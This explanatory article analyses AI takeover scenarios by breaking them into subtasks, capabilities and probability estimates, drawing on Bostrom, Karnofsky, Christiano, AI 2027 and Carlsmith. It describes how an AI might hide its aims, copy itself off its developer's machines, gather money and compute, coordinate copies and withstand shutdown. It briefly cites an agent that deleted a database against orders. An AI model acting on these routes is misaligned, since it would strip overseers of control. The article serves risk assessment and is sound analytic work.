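# Breaking AI takeover scenarios into component tasks and required capabilities

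## What it means to decompose a takeover scenario

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems pursuing their own goals gain power over human affairs that people cannot take back. It has never happened, so nobody can estimate its likelihood from past cases or safely stage one as an experiment. To estimate how likely it is, analysts usually break a takeover scenario into smaller parts: what the AI would have to do, and the conditions that would have to hold while it did so. A decomposition consists of these parts and the logic that connects them. Analysts of nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control often use structured methods of this kind. These methods are not yet widely used in AI risk assessment, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors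 from 13 countries.

### Takeover, misalignment and loss of control

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales treats takeover as AI systems themselves seizing power. He distinguishes this from a group of people using AI to seize power for itself, and from AI making the world too complex for humans to steer. He uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, including money and control of computing or energy technology. This explains why money and computers appear in takeover stories almost regardless of the AI's supposed goal.

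Bales also insists that an AI gaining power and humans losing it are separate events, and that the second needs its own argument. He distinguishes three kinds of loss. Under domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people can no longer get food and shelter or build a decent life. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops, though individuals may live comfortably. He concludes that the most radical forms would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative. Different end states require different steps, so an analyst has to specify the end state before listing the steps.

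A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe two ways this can happen, neither of which involves malice. Developers may specify a goal that is only a rough proxy for what they want, or the system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. In one example of the second, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies a narrower sense that suits takeover better, in which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. A chatbot that once produced threats against a user was misaligned in the broad sense, but it is far from clear that it was optimising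 for any effect in the world.

An AI system can be misaligned without there being a loss of control, the situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that developers could still control an unaligned system if their safety measures were good enough.

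Definitions of "loss of control" differ on how bad things must get before the term applies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compare two prominent ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that covers a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. The first *International AI Safety Report* requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, which excludes the database case. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works and judged only 12 concrete enough to quantify the damage. Eight of the 12 were "bounded", meaning very harmful but containable at a cost. The other four were "strict", meaning permanent and maximally severe, and all four ended in human extinction. Takeover is closer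 to the strict category, although it does not require extinction, since humans could be disenfranchised but still alive.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. In the passive kind, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen across a whole society as AI replaces human labour and thinking, and voting and consumer choice lose their influence. In the active kind, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control. This can happen gradually, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) treats speed as a separate dimension, from an instant to years.

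Takeover is active loss of control, so the scenario includes an agent whose tasks an analyst can list. Passive loss of control doesn't require anyone to outwit anyone else. A list of AI skills would therefore miss most of what drives it, and the analysis would have to start from institutions and incentives instead.

### Subtasks, capabilities and the logic between them

Bengio and colleagues name three factors behind active loss of control, which already form a coarse decomposition. AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy the systems where they have, or can gain, the access to do harm.

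A more detailed version starts with subtasks, which are the things the AI must do for the scenario to proceed, such as obtaining computing power. A capability is what a system can do when it tries and has suitable tools. Stix and colleagues define it as behaviour under ideal conditions, with good prompting and enough resources. Propensity is what the system tends to do in ordinary use. An affordance is a tool, channel or resource through which it can act. For example, even a very persuasive system needs an email account or another way to contact people. Stix and colleagues add permissions, which are the actions people have authorised. An agent may have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts, not to publish them.

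These terms describe behaviour. When Bengio and colleagues list deception as a capability, they mean outputs that systematically produce false beliefs in others, and they assume nothing about consciousness. Phrases such as "the AI wants money" are likewise best read as shorthand for what a system reliably does.

Engineers draw the parts of a scenario as a tree, with branches joined by AND gates and OR gates. An AND gate requires every branch below it, while an OR gate requires only one. An AI that fails at one branch of an AND gate therefore can't complete that path, but if it fails at one branch of an OR gate, it may be able to take another.

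Published lists often mix capabilities with subtasks. Casper and colleagues, for example, put persuasion, which is a skill, next to "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources", which is a task that different skills could accomplish. An AI could get money by trading, writing software for pay, committing fraud, or persuading somebody to donate. Persuasion could also help it recruit people and argue officials out of a shutdown. A jump in one skill can therefore make several subtasks easier at once, so an analyst who treats their difficulties as independent will be wrong. Weakness in one skill also does not show that a subtask is out of reach, because another skill may be enough.

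### One story at three grains

The grain of a decomposition is how finely it divides the scenario. An invented story makes the choice easier to see.

A freight company puts an AI agent in charge of scheduling its ships and lorries. Training has left the agent with the unintended goal of keeping its own schedules running, whatever the owners decide. It earns money on the side and uses some of it to rent computers, where it runs copies of itself. It pays some people and persuades others to sign contracts and speak for it in meetings. After a few years, ports and food suppliers in several countries depend on schedules that only the agent can produce. Governments then decide to switch it off, but they discover that doing so would stop food deliveries, so they back down and the agent sets the terms from then on.

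At the coarsest grain the story has two parts, with an AND gate between them:

- The agent is disposed to seek power against the wishes of the people responsible for it.
- It manages to get that power and keep it.

At a middle grain it has five, and the story as told needs them all:

| Part | Kind of part | Skills that could do it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on an unintended goal, and power serves that goal | Propensity | None; this part concerns what the agent tends to do |
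| It obtains money | Subtask | Trading, programming, persuasion |
| It obtains computing power outside its owners' control | Subtask | System administration, hacking, persuasion |
| It wins human helpers | Subtask | Persuasion, bargaining, management |
| It becomes too entrenched to remove | Part subtask, part condition of the world | Planning, logistics, persuasion |

Entrenchment depends on what ports, suppliers and governments do as well as on what the agent does. People hand over some of the control themselves, so even an active scenario can include a passive stage.

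At the finest grain, take only the computing power and split it again. Any one of three routes would do:

- The agent rents machines. For this it must have funds, *and* open an account with a cloud provider, *and* copy its own files across, *and* keep the copies running.
- A human helper supplies the machines.
- The agent takes over machines that belong to somebody else.

A step as specific as opening a cloud account can be checked against evidence. It can require proof of identity, and Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models of the time could not reliably pass such checks. This obstacle appears at the finest grain but not at the middle one, and so does the way around it, which is to use a human helper who has an identity document. The obstacle therefore blocks one branch for an agent working alone but has little effect on the scenario as a whole.

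### What the story leaves open

The two-part version, in which an AI gets power and keeps it, is easy to take in but almost impossible to test, because no experiment has that outcome. Smaller parts are easier to test, but having more of them creates more chances for error and makes it harder to multiply probabilities along the chain. There is also no agreed place to divide a scenario. Stix and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether self-replication is strictly necessary in scenarios based on "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of a system to copy and maintain itself in new surroundings. Google DeepMind's researchers first grouped deceptive alignment (roughly, a system hiding its misalignment) with deception and persuasion, then made it a separate research area a year later.

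The list of five parts is also incomplete. None of them requires the agent to go unnoticed, though an owner who spotted strange payments in the first month would have stopped the takeover. The list also jumps from resources to entrenchment without showing how money and computers give the agent a hold over governments, which is the gap Bales objects to. Omitting an AND condition makes the scenario look easier than it is, while omitting an OR branch makes it look harder. For example, if some government would gladly lend the agent its data centres, a table that counts only rented, borrowed and stolen machines will understate the risk.

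The remaining difficulty is finding a suitable measurement for each part. Earning money seems easy to measure, and Casper and colleagues cite existing projects in which agents earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. The test also needs to specify an amount, because paying a server bill takes far less money than gaining control over several countries' food supply. Propensity is harder to measure, since a system that recognises a test may behave differently in it. No test of the model alone could be enough to measure entrenchment, because it depends as much on the ports as on the model.

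Even good measurements of every part would not show how the parts work together. Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence on eight properties, including persuasion and strategic deception, but did not model how they work jointly. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on how to account for combinations. Casper and colleagues therefore treat laboratory demonstrations of replication or resistance to shutdown as early evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, likewise distinguishes loss of control from single unsanctioned acts in controlled settings.

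### What decompositions are for

The most direct use of a decomposition is deciding which tests to run. Casper and colleagues assign this role to risk modelling and forecasting, which show which evaluations are relevant to the likely and severe scenarios. For the freight story, the relevant tests would measure whether a model can pass an identity check, recruit a stranger over several weeks, or keep a copy of itself running after a fault. A general intelligence score would not measure these abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that most leading developers now test new models for some capabilities relevant to loss of control. The European code of practice obliges developers to assess the risk of loss of control.

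Companies also use decompositions to set thresholds in their safety policies, which are levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Many scenarios include an AI speeding up AI research, and Stix and colleagues quote how two companies had turned this into a threshold by 2025. Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's was that a model had been used to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates. Anthropic's threshold describes a skill and Google DeepMind's describes an effect in the world, so a model could cross either one without crossing the other. Stix and colleagues object that neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control, and that nobody yet knows at what level such a capability becomes dangerous. They propose working on different branches of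 the tree by restricting where people deploy AI systems, what tools the systems have and what they may do with them. This is reasonable when the branches join at an AND gate, because blocking one of them is enough to prevent the outcome, even if the others remain poorly understood.

The last use of decomposition is to find where people disagree. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) divides the argument for takeover into named premises: that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and that this will scale to the disempowerment of humanity. A critic can accept the first and reject the last. The paper itself questions the motive, arguing that even if power would be useful to an AI system, the system would also have to find the complete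 disempowerment of humanity an acceptable consequence of seeking it.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) applies a similar method to people's stated opinions, breaking them into causal chains. Among the pessimists, 12 speakers supplied 14 chains in which a superintelligence with misaligned goals displaces humanity. Four speakers supplied six chains in which AI becomes so much more intelligent than humans that they can no longer control or contest it. Both groups expect catastrophe, but the second group's chains have no step about misaligned goals. Good news about alignment ought to reassure the first group but might leave the second about as worried as before.

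## The tasks that written takeover scenarios give to an AI

Most of the subtasks that analysts discuss today appeared earlier in written scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI might take over. Some of these scenarios are passages in works of philosophy, and others are fiction. The subtasks in a scenario depend heavily on where the AI's advantage comes from. The AI may be far smarter than people, about as smart but present in huge numbers, or already in charge of things people can't do without.

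### Scenarios that rely on superhuman skill

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known early takeover scenario, which has four phases, in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that depends on them to improve it. In the second, the AI becomes better at designing AI than they are, and it improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. The third phase is covert preparation, in which the AI hides its abilities and aims while it gathers what it needs. In the fourth, it drops the secrecy because nobody can stop it any longer.

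Bostrom also lists six "superpowers". A system has one of them if it is good enough at a strategically important kind of task. Each serves particular parts of the plan:

- Intelligence amplification is skill at improving AI systems, including itself. It drives the second phase and can supply the other five superpowers.
- Strategizing lets the AI plan towards distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents.
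- Social manipulation wins human supporters, gets the AI's keepers to release it, and steers governments and organisations.
- Hacking lets it break out of a closed system, take over computers, steal money, and seize infrastructure or military robots.
- Technology research produces weapons and surveillance systems.
- Economic productivity earns money, which buys influence, services and hardware.

The AI must complete all four phases (AND gates), but it can do much of the work in the third phase in more than one way (OR gates). It could get computing power by hacking, or by earning money and renting machines. It could act in the physical world through robots in an automated laboratory, or through people it has persuaded to help. For the last phase, Bostrom describes a sudden strike with new weapons that the AI has built and placed in secret, but he also mentions routes through politics, financial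 markets and existing weapons.

The second phase has no such alternatives. By the time Bostrom's AI starts gathering resources, it is already far more capable than anyone who might oppose it. The scenario therefore gives little guidance on how good at hacking or persuasion a weaker system would have to be, which people testing present-day models need to know.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a more detailed story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their fictional AI, Sable, belongs to a company that rents it out to many customers. Its copies secretly work together. Sable gets its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company and runs on machines the company does not control. It acquires money, recruits human helpers and arranges the release of an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors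 give AI systems more and more computing power in the hope of a cure, and robots replace the missing workers.

Sable does not make itself vastly more intelligent until late in the story, whereas the AI in Bostrom's scenario does so before almost everything else. Sable holds back because it can't be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals. If Sable's early steps are plausible, an AI could do a great deal of damage before it reached the level that Bostrom assumes from his third phase onwards.

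### Scenarios that rely on numbers

In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, questioned whether AI systems would need superhuman skills to take over. He starts with the usual list of skills: hacking software across the world, manipulating people, generating wealth quickly, planning better than any human could, and developing weapons that can overpower armies. He thinks many readers will already find that convincing, but he argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities would still be a problem.

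His reason is that training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a developer who has just trained the first human-level AI has enough computing power to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, each running for about a year. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses about 3 × 10²¹ operations a year, and the computing used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for that long. The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If each copy needed a hundred times more computing, there would be about three million.

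A population of that size could do what people do with a computer and an internet connection, such as take paid work, spend the earnings on more hardware, and recruit human allies. The allies, or machines that the AIs operate remotely, could set up sites where the AIs' servers were safe from anyone who wanted to switch them off. No individual AI would need to be a genius to do this. The scenario resembles a conflict between two populations, one of which can grow as fast as it can obtain chips.

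The key assumption in this argument is that several hundred million AI copies would turn against people at about the same time. That would be very hard to arrange among as many human strangers. It is less far-fetched for copies of one model, since they share the same training and so probably the same dispositions. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how a takeover could happen, and Shulman made a related point. He said that many safety schemes rely on some AI systems to police others, and that these schemes would fail if all the systems wanted a takeover and saw a chance to coordinate.

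### Scenarios that rely on authority people have granted

In both kinds of scenario so far, the AI has to acquire most of what it uses. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano (2023) instead imagines a world in which AI systems already run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most computer code, make most trades and would fight any war. Other AI systems do most of the monitoring, because events move too fast and are too complicated for people to follow. He thinks that if all those systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed.

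Christiano does not consider it controversial that AI systems could take over if they acted collectively. Even in his optimistic futures they could, but they don't want to. The difficult claims are about why systems would want to take over and why so many would fail together. He considers two routes. In one, systems trained to get high scores learn that the best way to get them is to seize control of the scoring. In the other, a system only appears to share its developers' goals. He said in 2023 that if every deep-learning system of the time had turned against people at once, humanity would probably have been fine. In this scenario the danger therefore grows with deployment, even if each system becomes no more capable.

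In *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, AIs take over using both superhuman skill and authority that people grant them. The scenario has two endings, and the takeover happens in the one where the United States keeps racing China. A fictional company uses an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research. Staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, but the company keeps using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice and, because they fear China, build robot factories and new weapons under its direction. The American and Chinese AIs eventually agree on a joint successor, which people welcome as a guarantee of peace. Once the robot economy no longer needs human workers, this successor kills most of humanity with biological weapons.

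Agent-5's owners supply its servers and money, so it doesn't have to steal servers or earn income in secret. But it has to persuade powerful people for years without losing their trust. It also needs machinery to be built quickly. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that car factories could switch to making robots, much as civilian factories switched to military goods in wartime. Until there were enough robots, AI systems could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. How quickly this could happen depends on physical limits as much as on AI.

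### Christiano's scenario of November 2026

Christiano returned to the subject in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. By then he ran the Alignment Research Center and sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself. He described a takeover after which anyone who tried to stop the AI systems, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

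The scenario begins inside one AI company, where AI systems take over more and more of the research and so speed up their own improvement. Christiano thinks the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything within four years, and possibly much sooner (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, summarises the order of events Christiano gave in an interview a few days after the lectures. A group of agents gains effective control of the company that made it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take control of the internet's infrastructure and finally overthrow the US government. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, in *Експерт от OpenAI* (2026), reports a version from the lectures in which the AI also takes over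 other organisations and wins people to its side as it spreads. Christiano sees the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as following much of the same sequence on a small scale.

Christiano discusses four areas in which AIs would have an advantage over humanity: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Hacking, politics and persuasion, and new weapons correspond closely to Bostrom's hacking, social manipulation and technology research. Drones and robots are an affordance, since the AI would commandeer machines that people had built. Christiano does not list earning money, perhaps because an AI that controls a large technology company already has plenty of money.

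He also explains why people could not simply switch the systems off. Many people would have to agree to a shutdown, and BetaKit reports his warning that AI systems could disrupt their efforts to coordinate. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he says the AI could do this by recruiting human allies and playing people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then took drastic action, an ordinary person might not know whether the problem was a rogue AI, or a government or technology company abusing AI. Opponents of the shutdown would have a respectable reason to resist it, and some might be right that the government was abusing AI.

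Competition also makes it hard to stop using AI, because people who stop put themselves at a disadvantage against companies and countries that continue. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the interview that Häggström summarises, Christiano adds that the leading companies have weak security. If one of them paused because its newest model was dangerous, another country might steal the model, and the pause would then be much harder to sustain. Competition and theft would both help the AI without requiring any skill on its part.

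One part of his position has changed since 2023. His earlier scenario took place in a world that had already handed most of its economy to AI. He now argues, in Patel's interview, that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for humans to control. People could therefore lose control after giving AI much less authority, covering only one company's research.

### Comparing the subtasks

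A subtask is "required" if the story as told would stop without it, "optional" if the story presents it as one of several routes or as a help, and "absent" if the AI never has to do it. The last three rows apply the same labels to the AI's sources of advantage.

| | Bostrom | Karnofsky | *AI 2027* | Yudkowsky and Soares | Christiano (2023) | Christiano (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve AI systems | Required | Optional | Required | Required | Absent | Required |
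| Hide its aims | Required | Optional | Required | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Escape its developer's computers | Optional | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Required |
| Obtain money or computing power | Optional | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Required |
| Win people over | Optional | Optional | Required | Required | Absent | Optional |
| Hack other people's systems | Optional | Optional | Optional | Required | Optional | Required |
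| Gain control of robots or factories | Optional | Optional | Required | Required | Absent | Optional |
| Develop new weapons | Optional | Optional | Required | Required | Absent | Optional |
| Coordinate many AIs or copies | Absent | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Withstand an attempted shutdown | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Required | Required |
| *Superhuman skill* | Required | Absent | Required | Required | Optional | Required |
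| *Great numbers* | Absent | Required | Optional | Optional | Required | Required |
| *Granted authority* | Absent | Optional | Required | Optional | Required | Required, in one company |

Some of these labels are debatable because authors rarely say what would happen if a step failed. Even so, no subtask is required in all six scenarios. Coordination is required in five, more than any other subtask. It has no counterpart among Bostrom's superpowers because he describes a single system, and a test that runs only one agent would not measure it.

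The AI needs either to hide or to survive attempts to shut it down. In the three scenarios that require concealment, nobody seriously tries to switch the AI off until it is too late. In the other three, the AI can succeed even if people notice, provided it can withstand their response. An evaluation showing that a model is bad at keeping secrets would therefore be reassuring about Bostrom's scenario but much less so about Karnofsky's.

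"Win people over" covers several different abilities. Bostrom stresses manipulation. Karnofsky adds threats and sincere promises of good treatment. Shulman's examples in Patel's interview include offering technology to countries that cooperate and threatening mutual destruction with biological weapons. A government that accepts an honest offer of better technology has not been deceived, so a test of how well a model can change people's minds would be weak evidence of whether it could win support this way.

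The column for Yudkowsky and Soares has the most required steps, but this reflects the form of their scenario more than anything about AI. They tell a story, so they have to choose one route and narrate it, whereas Bostrom can briefly list three. More steps look necessary when a story is told more completely.

### How much a story can prove

A scenario is good evidence against the claim that no route to takeover exists. For example, one coherent account of how software without a body might threaten an army is enough to answer someone who thinks it never could. Shulman goes further in the same interview, arguing that if an event is likely, it shouldn't be hard to produce concrete examples of how it could happen, much as one might draw samples from a probability distribution. Being unable to produce any would be evidence that the event is unlikely.

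That test is reasonable, but passing it shows less than it seems to. Authors pick routes that they can imagine and that readers can follow, and they read each other's work. Bostrom's book retells an older scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI orders custom DNA by mail, and Karnofsky opens with a list much like Bostrom's. Hacking, persuasion and new weapons recur partly because the authors influence each other, so six scenarios are much weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

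Authors also tend to leave out the branches where the AI fails or stops. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes some for Christiano's scenario. An AI that seized its scoring system might collect its reward and have no further goals. It might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice while they could still repair the damage. Mowshowitz accepts that such an incident could escalate into a takeover, but he suspects that many people don't, and he calls this a key crux. Settling it would take evidence, which the story alone can't provide, about what AI systems do after a first success.

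A story also cannot show that its steps are necessary. Christiano said of his own talk in 2023 that a listener could remove almost any single thing he had said and some risk would remain. A critic who refutes one step has therefore ruled out only one route to takeover.

Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. The invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

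Readers can make the same mistake with takeover scenarios. "An AI takes over after recruiting laboratory workers and releasing a virus" cannot be more probable than "an AI takes over", but it may well feel more probable. Someone who had dismissed takeover because they couldn't think of any route should still raise their estimate after reading a plausible one, but they shouldn't raise it further each time the author adds a convincing detail.

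Many authors reply that they never meant their stories as predictions. Bostrom tells readers not to fixate on the concrete details, which he says are unknowable and only illustrative. The safety researcher Joshua Clymer has written a story of a takeover within two years, and Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* presents it as "fictional yet plausible". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to playing against a strong chess program. You can predict that it will beat you but not which moves it will make, because if you could predict its moves, you would play as well as it does.

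This is a fair answer to a critic who objects only to a detail such as the virus in Sable's story, but it is a weaker argument that an AI could take over. People are confident about the chess program because it has won many games under fixed rules, and there is no comparable record of AI systems against governments. The analogy assumes that the AI is the stronger player, which is the point in dispute. Testers also have nothing to measure if the argument relies on plans that no human could think of.

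Shulman's version of the reply is more useful because it turns an illustration into questions that can be answered. In Metacast's transcript of his interview, he grants that nobody can know in advance which software flaw an AI would exploit, or the DNA sequence of a new pathogen. But he says people know a fair amount about how hacking, biology and power politics work, and can ask how effective each channel would be for an AI that did at least as well as capable humans.

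The reply applies less to *AI 2027*. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, its authors describe it as a scenario that tries to forecast the next few years, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he expects the default path to end in takeover. Readers can therefore check its dates and intermediate steps against events. Successful early predictions would give some reason to trust the authors' judgement about AI progress, but much less reason to trust the ending, which depends on different assumptions about persuasion, robots and war.

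Christiano offers his probabilities as subjective opinion and says that no quantitative model exists to supply them. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. By mid-November he told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. The two estimates may not answer quite the same question, but he also says he changed his mind about how fast things could go because of AI systems' recent performance on mathematics and computer science research, and recent reports by Anthropic and the evaluation group METR on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. That evidence is about when very capable systems might arrive, and Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much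 the same world in 2016.

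## Step-by-step probability arguments and the choice of grain

A written scenario describes one route to takeover but gives no probability of takeover. To estimate that probability, some analysts divide the claim that takeover will happen into premises, give each a probability and multiply these together. The result depends on the probabilities they choose and can also depend on how many premises they use.

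### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

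Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running total | What it is mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Capability |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Economics |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Alignment |
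| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Propensity, partly capability |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | Capability against opposition |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | Values |

Carlsmith calls his estimate of about 5% "highly-unstable". When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to several premises can produce a shift of that size, since raising the probabilities of premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 by a fifth each would double the total.

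Premises 1 and 5 depend most on capability. Premise 1 is about whether sufficiently able systems will exist. Premise 5 is about whether they would win, which depends on how their abilities compare with the defences of the time. Carlsmith discusses eleven factors that bear on premise 5, including secrecy, hacking, computing power, money, human labour, coordination and weapons. Almost every subtask in the written scenarios therefore falls under this one premise, which has a single probability of 40%. A tester who finds that models have become much better at hacking has reason to raise that probability, but can't tell from the argument by how much.

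Other authors have divided the same argument in different places. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that some systems will develop misaligned goals from the claim that some of those systems will seek power. Carlsmith's third premise covers both. Separating them helps a reader who accepts the first claim but doubts the second.

### Two premises and four ways to survive

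Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The paper describes two ways for each to fail:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
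- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate that chance by multiplying four probabilities of failure, each assuming that the earlier safeguards have failed. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance of working gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each one a 10% chance gets about 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each one a 90% chance gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident and that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

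To illustrate how disagreements compound, they mistakenly claim that the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That ratio applies to their estimates of the chance of destruction, which are 65.61% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist. Their estimates of the chance of survival are about 34% and 99.99%, so the optimist's is only about three times as high.

Their 5% doesn't confirm Carlsmith's, because the two estimates cover different periods and outcomes. Theirs covers a few thousand years, while his covers the decades to 2070. Theirs also includes destruction by terrorists who misuse AI. But it counts a world where AI systems hold political control and leave people free in their private lives as survival, although that world is a takeover under the definition used here.

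Under the two-premise version, a sceptic has to say which safeguard will work and why, which is harder than finding a weak step in a story about doom. Someone who thinks AI has an 80% chance of plateauing still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total probability of doom below 5%, they must also think that alignment or oversight would save humanity more than 75% of the time.

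### What the number of steps does to the total

Suppose an analyst divides a takeover into three steps and gives each an 80% chance. The overall probability is 0.8³, or 51%. A colleague divides the same takeover into twelve steps, also feels that 80% is about right for each, and gets 7%. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, because both are for the same event.

| Number of steps | Total if every step is 80% | Chance per step needed to keep the total at 51% |
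|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 80% |
| 6 | 26% | 89% |
| 12 | 7% | 95% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 97% |

Probability theory doesn't favour either grain. The chance that steps A, B and C all happen is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and this holds however finely someone cuts the scenario. The colleague's mistake is to keep using 80% for smaller steps. If each of the three original steps becomes four, the new ones must average about 95%. People often hesitate to give such high numbers, particularly if they have learned to distrust overconfidence.

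The later probabilities also have to reflect the steps already passed, because the same cause can help at many steps. Imagine that analysts can't tell whether a future AI will be generally competent and think it equally likely either way. A competent AI has a 95% chance at each step and an incompetent one has 65%, so the average is still 80%. The chance of passing all twelve steps is now

½ × 0.95¹² + ½ × 0.65¹² ≈ 27%,

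about four times the 7% that comes from treating the steps as unrelated. An AI that has passed eleven steps is almost certainly the competent kind, so its chance at the twelfth is about 95%.

Failures cluster as well, so the chance of failing all three steps rises from 0.8% to about 2%. An early failure is therefore evidence that the AI would struggle later too. An analyst who leaves out the shared cause will overestimate the chance of partial success and underestimate the chances of complete success and complete failure.

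Carlsmith's premises may also have shared causes. A sudden jump in AI ability, for example, would leave less time to solve alignment and to correct failures after deployment, making premises 3 and 5 both more likely. His method allows for this, since he estimates the probability of premise 5 assuming that premise 3 is true. But it is hard to imagine that assumption vividly enough to raise the estimate as much as it should.

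### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives his example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about a 2% chance of passing all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 75%.

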